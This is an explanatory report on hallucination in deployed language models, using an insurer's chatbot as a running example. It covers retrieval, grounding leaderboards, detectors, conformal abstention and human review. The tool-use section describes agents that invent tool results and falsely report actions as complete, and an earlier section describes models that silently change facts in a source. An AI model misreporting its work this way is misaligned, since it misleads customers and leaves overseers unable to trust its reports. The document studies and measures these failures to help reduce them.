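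The software then selects the highest-scoring passages, perhaps five. The two editions of the policy differ by one number, so their scores will be almost identical and the old one may come first. The deployer has to store each edition's dates and search only the one in force when the pipe burst, or both may reach the model. Alansari and Luqman name conflicting sources as one reason systems that write answers from several documents are so prone to hallucination.

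Next, the software inserts the selected passages into the model's input, together with the system prompt and the question. Adding more passages makes it more likely that the right one is included, but the extra material can distract the model.

The model then writes its answer, which may include claims that are not in the passage. For example, it may correctly explain the 30-day rule and then add that the insurer will pay for a hotel.

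The last step is the citation, and if the model writes it, the link may lead to a real page that does not support the claim. Air Canada's chatbot, for example, linked to a page that contradicted its answer.

Failures at different steps add up. To use invented numbers, suppose the index contains the right passage for 98% of questions, the software selects it for 92% of those, and the model then answers correctly 95% of the time. Customers would get a correct, supported answer to about 86% of their questions. Even a perfect system prompt could only raise the model's 95% to 100%, which would bring the total to about 90%.

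### How much does retrieval help?

The fairest test gives one model the same questions with and without retrieval. Fan and colleagues did this with their three-turn conversations. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated about 60% of the time without web search and a little over 30% with it. The judge read the model's cited sources in full, so citing a real source was not enough to pass.

Four other comparisons used weaker models. *CUE-R* (2026) gave a small open model 200 questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026) tried two research agents for finding literature on 250 questions about nuclear fusion. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports how earlier Gemini models did on two-step questions, such as where Yoko Ono's spouse was born. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026)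 includes a pilot study with 200 questions.

| Test | Model | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions needing several articles, share right | Qwen-3 8B | 22% | 58% |
| Fusion questions, mean score | Gemma 4 | 34.7 | 48.5 and 49.4 |
| Two-step questions, share right | Earlier Gemini models | 30% | 38% |
| Pilot study, share matching the reference answer exactly | Qwen2.5-7B | 16.5% | 14.0% |

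In the pilot study, retrieval made the answers worse. Even when the researchers gave the models passages that contained the answer, the seven-billion-weight model failed in 85% of cases. On questions the models could already answer, adding passages lowered their accuracy, and whether the passage contained the answer made no significant difference for models smaller than seven billion weights. Exact matching is a harsh way to score because it marks a correct answer wrong if it is worded differently. However, Qwen-3 8B is about the same size as Qwen2.5-7B and gained a lot from retrieval in the other test, so a deployer who picks a small model to save money can't tell from its size how well it will use documents.

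Retrieval helped GPT-5.4 little on the fusion questions. It helped Gemma 4 by reducing serious physics errors, but GPT-5.4 could probably get most of that physics right without it. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) describes a similar pattern in hallucination detection, where web search helped weaker models more than strong ones. A weaker model with search could still do worse than a top model without it.

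A strong model has no such advantage on an insurer's own 30-day rule. The closest parallel is a test in *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which asked models about Aventuria, a fictional world. Without retrieval, two models of different sizes both scored close to the minimum, and every version with retrieval did far better. Both models hallucinated, but the larger one named things that exist elsewhere in Aventuria, while the smaller one made up things that don't exist there at all. For an insurer, the larger model's errors may be more dangerous, because a real clause from the wrong product is harder to spot than an invented one.

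### Legal research tools

Legal publishers were early sellers of RAG products, and some advertised theirs as free of hallucination. In 2024 Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on more than 200 legal questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. Each tool hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions.

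The vendors have had more than two years to improve these products, so the figures are out of date. The newer results from Fan and colleagues include legal questions, but they come from general models with web search. A product that searches a curated collection of case law could do better or worse. The way of counting errors still applies, because a law firm that only checks whether the cited cases exist will miss every citation to a real case that decided something else.

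### Errors when the model has the right document

A wrong answer from a RAG system may come from a failed search or from a misread passage. Two public leaderboards give every model the document, so they measure only misreading.

Vectara, which sells RAG software, asks models to summarise articles and uses its own detector to score each summary from 0 to 1. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Articles that a model declines to summarise don't count towards its hallucination rate, so Vectara also publishes the share of articles each model summarised.

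In late 2025 Vectara replaced its 1,000 articles with more than 7,700, because the leading models had become hard to tell apart. The new articles run to as many as 32,000 tokens, and about half are complex, such as the reference manual for a computer chip. They raised hallucination rates sharply, so rates from the old and new sets can't be compared. At launch, the best model on the new set was the small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro was at 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%.

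Google DeepMind (2025) launched the other leaderboard, FACTS, with the data-science platform Kaggle in December 2025. In the grounding part, one of four, a model gets a document and a request, such as a question about a medical study, and has to write a long answer using only that document. Cheng and colleagues count an answer as accurate only if the document supports every claim that needs support and the answer deals with the request. The second condition stops a model from scoring well with "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" when the user asked for the reasons.

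| Model | Accurate, with the document supplied | Right from memory | Right with web search | Wrong with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74% | 63% | 64% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70% | 31% | 60% | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 70% | 56% | 78% | 13% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69% | 76% | 84% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% | 31% | 73% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 43% | 62% | 25% |

Each part uses different questions, so the gap between the memory and search columns does not measure the benefit of search, but models can be fairly compared within a column. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered far fewer questions from memory than Gemini 3 Pro but did just as well with a document. A deployer whose chatbot works only from the deployer's own documents may therefore be paying for knowledge the chatbot doesn't need.

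The failure rates in the first column, 26% to 50%, are much higher than Vectara's. FACTS requires longer answers, fails those that evade the request, and uses two language models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, as judges. The judges seem too strict. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human raters on 320 answers, and the precision and recall they report imply that the humans accepted 252 answers, GPT-5 accepted 205 and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 245. The two judges' average score on these answers is therefore 70%, compared with 79% from the humans. Although GPT-5 was stricter overall, it accepted 22 answers that the humans had rejected.

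The grounding part uses the same documents and requests as an earlier version of FACTS, but that version had three older models as judges, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable either. Newer models have since replaced all the models in the table.

The prompts in both leaderboards already include an instruction to stick to the source. Vectara's says "Do not infer. Do not use your internal knowledge", and every request in the grounding part of FACTS has a similar instruction. Models made errors at the rates above despite having the right document and such an instruction. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), co-written by Vectara researchers, also reports that models given the source still frequently add unsupported claims or contradict it.

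### When the model corrects the source

Some answers are true but unfaithful to their source. *Harmful Factuality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student's essay that calls Confucius a US philosopher of the Civil War period. A teacher asks for a summary, and the model describes Confucius as a Chinese philosopher of the Spring and Autumn period. The teacher would not learn from the summary that the student had made a mistake. A lawyer who asks for a summary of a witness statement has the same problem if the model corrects the witness's dates without flagging the change.

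Li and colleagues altered names in 1,000 Wikipedia texts and asked models to summarise them, to measure how often the models restored the original names. GPT-4o did so in 5.4% of cases when the replacement was a name close to the original in an embedding model, and in 2.1% when a language model chose a plausible alternative of the same type.

These rates look low because the summaries left out about four-fifths of the altered names. Of the names that did appear, altered or original, GPT-4o silently restored 32% with the first method and 10% with the second. The second figure is probably the better guide for business documents, because the first method could turn a name of several words into one odd word, which a model might repair from the surrounding text.

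Li and colleagues conclude that larger models restore names more often. GPT-4o restored about twice as many names as GPT-4o-mini with the first method, and Llama 8B more than twice as many as Llama 1B. But the highest rate, 7.7%, came from o4-mini, a small reasoning model, so size can't be the whole explanation. They also found that models corrected names in the first quarter of a text about twelve times as often as names in the last quarter, partly because summaries mostly leave out what comes late. Among names that did appear in the summaries, the ratio was about two to one.

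An instruction to use only the given text roughly halved the rate for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. It is only two sentences long and would be worth adding to the insurer's prompt. If most home policies in the training data allow 60 days, a model could replace this insurer's 30 days with 60 in the same way. The risk may be smaller than in the experiment, which used well-known facts from Wikipedia and models that are now old. A deployer can check by changing a few numbers in its own documents and seeing whether the answers give the new numbers or the original ones.

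### Why weak search results still invite a guess

If the search finds only the page about boiler repairs, the model has an official document from the right insurer on roughly the right subject, but not the answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing when a search fails, and here the model can make its guess convincing by borrowing terms from the boiler page.

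*HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani, August 2026), a test from the industry research site AIMultiple, measures a version of this by asking models for a metric that the document they are given doesn't contain. GPT-5.5 avoided inventing one 98.1% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6%, and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%. Claude Fable 5, running as an agent, never invented one. Guessing from an inadequate document is therefore largely avoidable for some models. But a missing metric is an easier case than the boiler page, which might well contain a sentence about water damage that looks like an answer.

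The search part of FACTS tests models on questions whose answers are available but hard to find. All models used the same search engine, and Cheng and colleagues removed questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without it. Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on 17% of the questions and was wrong on 10%. GPT-5.1 abstained on 13% and was wrong on 25%. More searching didn't guarantee better answers. Gemini 3 Pro, the most accurate model, averaged 3.4 searches per question, while o4-mini averaged 4.7 and got 66% right.

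A deployer can set a minimum similarity score and have the software decline to answer when no passage reaches it. This catches questions about subjects the documents don't cover at all. A minimum score would not reliably filter out the boiler page, which scores well because it is about pipes, water and the same insurer.

### Calculators, databases and code

To use a tool, the model writes a request in a fixed format, such as the name of a database and a policy number. The deployer's software runs the request and adds the result to the model's input. A calculator prevents arithmetic errors. With a database lookup, the model doesn't have to guess which policy "my policy" refers to, and a few lines of code will count the Ds in DEEPSEEK correctly every time.

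The tool runs the request as written, so it doesn't correct errors in it. Suppose the customer's repair costs €2,300 and the current policy makes her pay the first €400, so the insurer should pay €1,900. If the model uses the €250 from the old edition instead, the calculator does the arithmetic correctly but returns €2,050. Similarly, a search for a mistyped policy number finds nothing, and the model may then tell the customer that she isn't insured.

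Agents, which take several steps on their own and can change records as well as read them, can make two further errors. The first is inventing a tool result. The model processes requests, results and answers as text, so it can write something that looks like a database record without having sent a request, and not every model lets the deployer force it to send one. The second is falsely reporting that an action is complete. For example, the chatbot tells the customer that it has registered her claim when the claims system returned an error or was never contacted.

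Surge AI, a company that supplies training data, tests how well agents follow long company policies while using internal tools. Claude Opus 5.5 had the top score, 52.3%, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 47.1%. Gemini 4 Argon, which has one of the lowest hallucination rates on short factual questions, scored only 36.6%. These scores don't show how many of the failures involved an invented result or a false report, and many may be ordinary oversights. But when agents score this low on office work, it matters a great deal whether they report their failures.

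The deployer can measure false reports more easily than most hallucinations because its own systems record which actions were completed. If the chatbot told 400 customers last month that it had registered their claims, and the claims system contains 396 of them, the false-report rate is 1%. The deployer can also prevent most of these errors by having software, rather than the model, send the confirmation, and only after the claims system has returned a reference number.

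### Letting the model only select or quote

In the strictest design, staff write and approve a set of answers, the model picks the number of the one that fits, and the software displays that text, so the customer never sees anything the model wrote. A looser design lets the model quote sentences from approved documents, and the software checks that each quotation matches the source word for word. Templates are between these two in strictness. Staff might approve the sentence "Your cover for water damage stops after __ days away", and the software fills the gap from the customer's record.

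Alansari and Luqman report that models hallucinate less often when they choose from fixed options, and that summaries made of extracted sentences are less prone to hallucination than paraphrased ones. A model that can only choose from approved answers cannot send a customer a sentence it invented. It can still pick the wrong answer, and an approved answer can be out of date.

Quotations can also mislead. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system that repaired unsupported claims by replacing them with source sentences. In one case, it replaced a claim about a restaurant's ambiance with a sentence from the source about the menu. An exact quotation of the 30-day rule would mislead the customer with the burst pipe if it left out the exception for people who turned their water off.

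The main drawback is that approved answers don't cover every case. An approved answer can state the rule but can't apply it to a customer who was away for 40 days, came home for a night in the middle and turned off only the hot water. Deleting unsupported text can also remove correct information. In another example from the same study, a claim combined an unsupported date with a correct prison sentence, and the method that could only delete text removed both.

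Whether the restriction is worthwhile depends on what happens to the questions the chatbot can't answer. Suppose the insurer gets 10,000 questions a month. A chatbot that writes freely from retrieved passages answers 9,500 and gets 4% wrong, giving 380 false answers. One that selects from approved texts answers 7,000 and picks the wrong text 1% of the time, giving 70. The restriction therefore avoids 310 false answers but sends another 2,500 questions to staff. If each costs €6 to handle, that adds €15,000, or about €48 per false answer avoided. That would be cheap for questions about whether a claim is covered, but probably too expensive for questions about opening hours. The insurer could therefore restrict answers about coverage and let the model write freely about opening hours.

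## Can software catch false answers before they reach the user?

The home insurer's chatbot can write a false answer even when its input contains the right policy wording. Software called a detector can check the answer before the customer sees it. Most detectors score each answer on how likely it is to be false and flag it if the score passes a cut-off that the deployer sets.

### Asking the same question several times

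DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, and the disagreement was a warning. A consistency check looks for such disagreement automatically. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) had GPT-3 write a Wikipedia-style passage about a subject and then 20 more from the same prompt. In one version, a language model judges whether each of the 20 supports a given sentence of the original. "Yes" counts as 0 and "no" as 1, and the average is the sentence's score. A sentence that 15 of the 20 passages fail to support scores 0.75.

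This check uses only the model's text, but it takes a lot of computation. The passages averaged eight sentences, so checking one means generating 20 more passages and making about 160 comparisons. The two-answer check that Kalai and colleagues ran on GPT-5 requires only one extra answer.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure how much the answers differ in meaning rather than in wording. Their software samples several answers, usually ten, and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. It then calculates

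SE = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of the answers in group k. A fuller version weights the answers by their token probabilities, but the simple one worked about as well.

Suppose the insurer's software asks five times when cover for water damage stops. The model answers "after 30 days away", "once the home has been empty for 30 days", "30 days", "after 60 days" and "after 45 days". The first three mean the same thing, so the groups have shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and

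SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.95

Five answers with the same meaning would score 0, and five with five different meanings would score 1.61. Software that compared only the exact wording would also give this example 1.61, because no two answers use the same words.

Software can make mistakes when it groups answers by meaning. When Farquhar and colleagues asked when BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. The software treated these as different and flagged a correct answer. Answers can also differ because more than one is correct. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) cites a test question about how many people sit on a criminal jury, for which 6, 7, 12 and 15 are all accepted because the number depends on the jurisdiction.

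### Reading probabilities and activations

If the developer reports token probabilities, software can flag answers that contain improbable tokens, with almost no extra computation. For a model like GPT-6 Astra, which doesn't report them, a deployer could run an open model over the finished answer and use that model's probabilities instead. However, *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* warns that these reflect the open model's uncertainty, not the original model's. Manakul and colleagues found this substitute noticeably worse than GPT-3's own probabilities.

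A probe is a small program that predicts from a model's internal activations whether its answer is right. To train one, somebody has to mark a set of the model's answers as right or wrong. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a trained probe needs much less computation per answer than repeated sampling. But according to *Decoding Memories* (2025), probes work poorly on subjects outside their training examples. Deployers also can't use a probe on a model they rent, because they can't see its activations.

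### Comparing the answer with a source, a judge or a database

Software can compare an answer with its source by splitting the answer into separate claims and having a model label each one as supported by the source, contradicted by it or absent from it. This could catch the chatbot's unsupported promise to pay for a hotel. The Munich court thought Google could run a very similar check on its overviews.

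Unsupported claims are harder to catch when they are true. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) reports that checking models missed some of these claims, probably because the claims matched what the models had learned. In a follow-up test, the models detected 88.1% of counterfactual errors. If most insurers pay for a hotel, a checking model may therefore accept the promise even though this insurer's policy doesn't mention it.

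A judge is a language model that rates another model's answer. *A Systematic Literature Review on Hallucination Detection Methods in LLMs* (Bestetti, Zhang and Stefanidis, 2026) found that 17 of 50 studies used a judge, more than used any other technique. Eleven of the 17 gave the judge no outside evidence, so it had to rely on what it had learned or on whether the answers were consistent.

A judge's task is easier if it only has to look for known errors. *MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026) gave judges a list of false statements that models had made about Monperrus's life and asked which ones appeared in each biography. Gemini 3 Pro found 87.5% of them, and 99% of its matches were right. GPT-4o mini found 34%, and only 25% of its matches were right. The insurer could compile a similar list from customers' complaints, but the judge would miss any falsehood that wasn't on it.

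Exact lookup uses ordinary code to extract a price, a policy number or a citation from the answer and compare it with a trusted record. For example, if an insurer's database gives a customer's limit as 30 days, the code can stop any answer that gives a different limit.

A database lookup catches an error that the other checks can miss. If the search retrieved the old edition of the policy, all five sampled answers might say 60 days, and the retrieved source would support them. But a lookup covers only the facts in the database, and for a citation it confirms only that the source exists.

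| Detector | What it needs | Usable through an API? | Main running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency check | Several answers | Yes | Extra answers and comparisons |
| Semantic entropy | Several answers, grouped by meaning | Yes | Extra answers and comparisons |
| Token probabilities | Probabilities from the developer | Only on some models | Very little |
| Probe | Activations and marked examples | Not on the rented model | Very little after training |
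| Comparison with a source | The source document | Yes | One or more calls per answer |
| Judge | A second model | Yes | One or more calls per answer |
| Exact lookup | A correct, current database | Yes | Very little, once built |

### How well do detectors work on recent models?

Researchers usually report a detector's AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Farquhar and colleagues measured an average of 0.79 for semantic entropy on open models that are now old.

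The results for newer models are lower. Pawar and colleagues at the bank BNY tested GPT-5.4 with ten answers per question, or 20 for the cheques. The table gives the AUROC of three of their 13 methods on five of their seven datasets. "Graded similarity" measures how similar the answers are without sorting them into groups. "Token probabilities" measures how much the average token probability varies between answers.

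| Task | Semantic entropy | Graded similarity | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law questions from AA-Omniscience | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Questions needing several facts | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Financial summaries | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Reading handwritten cheques | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

Semantic entropy did no better than guessing on three of these tasks, probably in part because of how Pawar and colleagues grouped the answers. They used embeddings, which can be almost identical for two sentences that differ by one digit, whereas Farquhar and colleagues had a language model compare the meanings. On the financial summaries, the software put all the samples in one group for 99% of the false answers. The graded measure did much better with the same samples, so many of them must have differed in ways that the grouping missed.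 A deployer whose answers contain amounts or dates should compare these directly.

No method scored best in every comparison. Each dataset had at most 200 examples, and on every dataset the uncertainty range for the best method's score overlapped with the range for at least one other method. Classifiers that combined the token and meaning signals came within 0.05 of the best score in 20 of 26 comparisons across four models, but they need labeled examples from the deployer's own field.

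*DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) compared consistency checks, token probabilities and judges on answers from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On trivia, the best method of each type scored between 0.63 and 0.68. On questions about well-known and obscure subjects from Wikipedia, the range was 0.69 to 0.80. These scores are somewhat inflated, because Chauhan chose the best method of each type using the same questions that produced the scores.

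How well a detector works also depends on the subject of the questions. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports that semantic entropy scored 0.88 on trivia and 0.69 on medical questions with the same small Llama model. A vendor's trivia score is therefore weak evidence of how well its detector will work in a hospital.

### Errors that a model repeats

A consistency check can't catch an error that the model makes every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, sampled 15 extra answers per question from open models and separated the errors that the models repeated every time from those that varied. Semantic entropy, a consistency check, scored 0.82 to 0.92 on the varying errors but 0.36 to 0.54 on the repeated ones.

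That result is true almost by definition, since answers that all agree have zero entropy. More worryingly, varying errors became much rarer in larger models, while repeated errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. If this also holds for current models, upgrading the model makes a consistency check less useful, because the check misses a larger share of the remaining errors. Ganesh and Shokri (2026) make the broader point in *Rethinking Hallucinations* that detection techniques "detect consistency, not correctness".

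Probes did better on the repeated errors. They scored 0.75 to 0.86 when Tan and colleagues trained and tested them on the same kind of question, and 0.69 to 0.79 when the test questions came from a different dataset.

Software can also compare answers from different models. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) therefore proposes sampling answers from several models and measuring how much they disagree, which a deployer can do through APIs.

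Tan and colleagues also ran answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B through Llama 3.1 70B and trained a probe on Llama's activations. On repeated errors in science questions, this probe scored 0.87, versus 0.83 for one trained on Qwen's own activations. The method needs only the text of Qwen's answers, so a deployer could run an open model on its own machines to check a rented one. But Tan and colleagues tested it only on answers from open models, and the checking model was much larger than the one it checked.

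### Judges that share the same gaps

A judge model that never learned Kalai's birthday can't verify the answer 03-07. A judge may also have learned the same popular misconception as the model it is checking, since developers train both on much of the same text.

Chauhan tested an extreme case with 500 questions that have no known answer. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash confidently made up answers to about nine in ten. Thirteen of the 15 detectors did worse than guessing on GPT-4o's responses. The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, came from a different developer but scored only 0.53. A probe on a small Llama model scored 0.72 on trivia, the subject of its training examples, but only 0.44 on the unanswerable questions.

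Chauhan recommends refusing questions outside the system's scope, or routing them to a search, before any detector scores them. The insurer could do this for questions about other companies' policies. Questions that look ordinary but that the documents don't answer are harder to filter out this way. For those, giving the judge the documents should help more than choosing a more capable judge, because the judge can then detect that the answer is missing.

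### What conformal abstention guarantees

A detector's score doesn't tell the deployer where to set the cut-off. Conformal abstention sets it using a calibration set, which is a collection of questions with known answers. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, had Google's Gemini Pro answer each question once and then ten more times. The confidence score was the number of extra answers that matched the first. The system abstains when the score is below a threshold, and the procedure picks the lowest threshold for which

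(wrong answers still given + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Here n is the number of calibration questions and α is the error rate that the deployer will accept. With 999 questions and an α of 5%, the system may give at most 49 wrong answers on the calibration set. With 19 questions it may give none, and with fewer than 19 no threshold satisfies the rule.

The guarantee caps the probability of answering a new question wrongly at α. This is a share of all questions, not just those the system answers. With α set at 5%, a system that answers 200 of 1,000 questions and gets 50 wrong meets the target, even though a quarter of its answers are false. A system that always abstains also meets it, as *Pause and Reflect* (2026) points out.

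The probability is also an average over all the calibration sets the deployer might have drawn, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that is too low. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues give a second bound for a deployer that wants more certainty. Under this bound, with 999 questions and an α of 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that the true rate is at most about 8.8%.

Whoever applies the method also has to decide what counts as a wrong answer, and the guarantee is only as reliable as that grading. On a dataset with many long answers, a common measure of word overlap misclassified 45 of 100 responses, while a language model with a tuned threshold misclassified four.

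In *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead set a minimum accuracy for the answers that reach the user. Suppose a model is right on 60% of the calibration questions, and a threshold lets through half of all its answers but 75% of the right ones. Then 0.75 × 0.6 / 0.5 = 90% of the answers let through are right, apart from a small correction for sample size. This measure is closer to what a customer cares about. But the calculation treats the 60% as exact, which is risky with a small calibration set. The version that worked best also needs the model's internal activations, and on average a quarter of the answers it gave were still wrong.

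All these guarantees depend on future questions resembling the calibration set. More precisely, the calibration questions and the new one must be exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. This assumption fails if, for example, the calibration set was collected in summer and a cold winter brings many questions about frozen pipes.

Changing the model's settings can break it too. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested a related method that outputs a set of possible answers, with a guarantee that the set will usually include the right one. On one test, the set contained the right answer 90% of the time when the settings matched those used in calibration, but only 64% on average when they differed. On common-sense questions the drop was smaller, from 91% to 83%. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*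 (2026) similarly found that guarantees for systems with retrieval often failed when the calibration data came from a different source. A deployer therefore has to recalibrate whenever the developer replaces the model or customers start asking about something new.

### Why most flags can be false alarms

Suppose a chatbot gives 100,000 answers, of which 3% are false. A detector catches 70% of the false answers and wrongly flags 10% of the true ones.

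| | False answers | True answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,100 | 9,700 | 11,800 |
| Not flagged | 900 | 87,300 | 88,200 |
| Total | 3,000 | 97,000 | 100,000 |

About 82% of the flags are false alarms, because true answers far outnumber false ones. The detector is still useful, because 1% of the answers it lets through are false, compared with 3% of all answers. Flagging 11,800 answers at random would have caught only about 354 false ones.

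This detector is also better than most of those described above. If the scores of true and false answers follow bell curves of equal width, catching 70% of errors with 10% false alarms corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.90. The best AUROC for GPT-5.4 on the finance and law questions was 0.72. On the same assumption, a detector with an AUROC of 0.72 that produced the same 9,700 false alarms would catch only about 970 of the 3,000 false answers.

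Raising the cut-off reduces false alarms but lets more errors through. This trade-off varies by task. Pawar and colleagues found that allowing 15% false alarms instead of 5% caught substantially more errors on the finance and law questions, but hardly any more on the financial summaries.

Running the detector only where errors are common can be more efficient. Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 answers are about whether a claim is covered, and 15% of those are false. If the 70% detector checks only these answers, it gives 1,050 correct flags and 850 false alarms. It catches half as many errors as before, with less than a tenth of the false alarms. The other 1,500 false answers go unchecked, which may be acceptable if they are mostly about low-stakes matters such as opening hours.

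### What to do with a flagged answer

Any check that runs before the customer sees the answer delays it, since the software has to wait for the complete text. Sampling ten answers at the same time takes little longer than sampling one, but it costs about ten times as much. How a flagged answer is handled usually matters more to the customer than the delay.

**Blocking the answer** adds no further delay, but in the example it leaves 11,800 customers without an answer, 9,700 of whom would have got a correct one. Blocking makes sense where a false answer could do serious harm, such as one about a drug dose.

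When the detector flags an answer, the software can generate a new one. The customer waits roughly twice as long but usually gets an answer. If the model lacks the fact, however, each new attempt is another chance for a false answer to get past the detector. If every attempt is false and the detector has an independent 30% chance of missing each one, the chance that a false answer gets through within three attempts is 66%. Changing the input before trying again is safer. In Gumaan's proposed workflow, for instance, a flag can trigger a search for relevant facts. The deployer should also limit the number of attempts.

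If the sampled answers disagree because the question was unclear, the chatbot can ask which policy the customer means. The customer then has to send another message, and some will give up. Asking doesn't help when the question was clear and the model lacks the answer.

**Handing the answer to a person** may make the customer wait minutes or hours, but the customer can still get a full answer. Reviewing the 11,800 flagged answers at three minutes each would take 590 hours of staff time, and the reviewers would still have to recognise which ones are false.

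The deployer can also show the answer with a warning. This keeps the chatbot fast and lets it answer every question, but the customer has to check the answer. Different detectors can trigger different actions. If an exact lookup finds that a price is wrong, the software can insert the right one immediately. If a judge flags a claim about coverage as possibly wrong, the software has no correction to insert, so the answer should go to a member of staff.

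## When does human checking work?

Passing a doubtful answer to a staff member helps only if that person notices when it is false. Many lawyers have filed documents that cite cases a language model invented, though they should be good at catching such errors. They are trained to check authorities, a legal database can show within a minute or so whether a case exists, and courts can punish them for citing one that doesn't.

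### Invented cases in court filings

The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions that deal with hallucinated material. It contained 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

The penalties can be substantial. Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) reports that a Canadian lawyer must pay the Law Society of Ontario $31,150, which an expert called the highest such figure from any Canadian court or tribunal. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with invented authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third said he had received the filing at the last minute,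 though he accepted responsibility for its errors.

Some lawyers fail to check even after a court has caught them. Masnick reported on the blog Techdirt in June 2026 that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a US campaign group, had filed a brief that cited fake cases, and that their corrected version did too.

The 2,334 cases in Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* can't show how common such failures are. The database includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, plus some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It leaves out fake citations that went unnoticed, and nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI.

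Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He attributes the fall largely to better models and tools, and told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. But some of the remaining errors may be harder to detect, such as citations to real cases that decided something else.

Consultancies have made similar mistakes. In October 2025 Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a report to the Australian government. The report had to be corrected after an academic found references to papers that didn't exist. *A major KPMG report on AI* (Hale, 2026) describes hallucinations in a KPMG report about AI.

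### Invented references in research papers

For research papers, fabricated references can be counted against a known total. Maxim Topaz and colleagues at Columbia University checked 97.1 million references in biomedical papers and published the results in *The Lancet* in May 2026. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, as CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

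About 9% of the references the researchers' software flagged were probably false alarms. The researchers also couldn't tell whether a language model had invented a particular reference or it came from a paper mill, a business that sells fraudulent papers. According to Practical Neurology, the researchers left out references without a PubMed identifier, so they could have missed many invented ones.

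Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, used a different method. They measured the share of references that matched no known work and subtracted the share from before language models were widely used. By August 2025 the excess was 0.27% of references in a sample of journal papers from PubMed Central, roughly 20 times the rate the Columbia figures imply for the end of 2025. The missing identifiers probably explain part of the gap.

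Editors and peer reviewers removed few of these references. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 preprints (papers posted before peer review) to their published versions and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there. Reviewers rarely look up every reference, so this measures ordinary practice rather than what a determined checker could do. If 0.27% of references are fake, a reviewer would have to look up about 370, on average, to find one.

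Corrections after publication are rarer still. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team flagged remain uncorrected.

### How experts respond to wrong advice

Automation bias means accepting automated advice without enough scrutiny. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and conventional resources.

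For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. This group averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the physicians who received error-free advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

The trial had no group without AI, so the 14-point difference doesn't measure how much worse the physicians did with wrong advice than they would have done alone. Even a physician who ignored every wrong recommendation would have missed the help that the other group got. But the training clearly didn't make the errors harmless.

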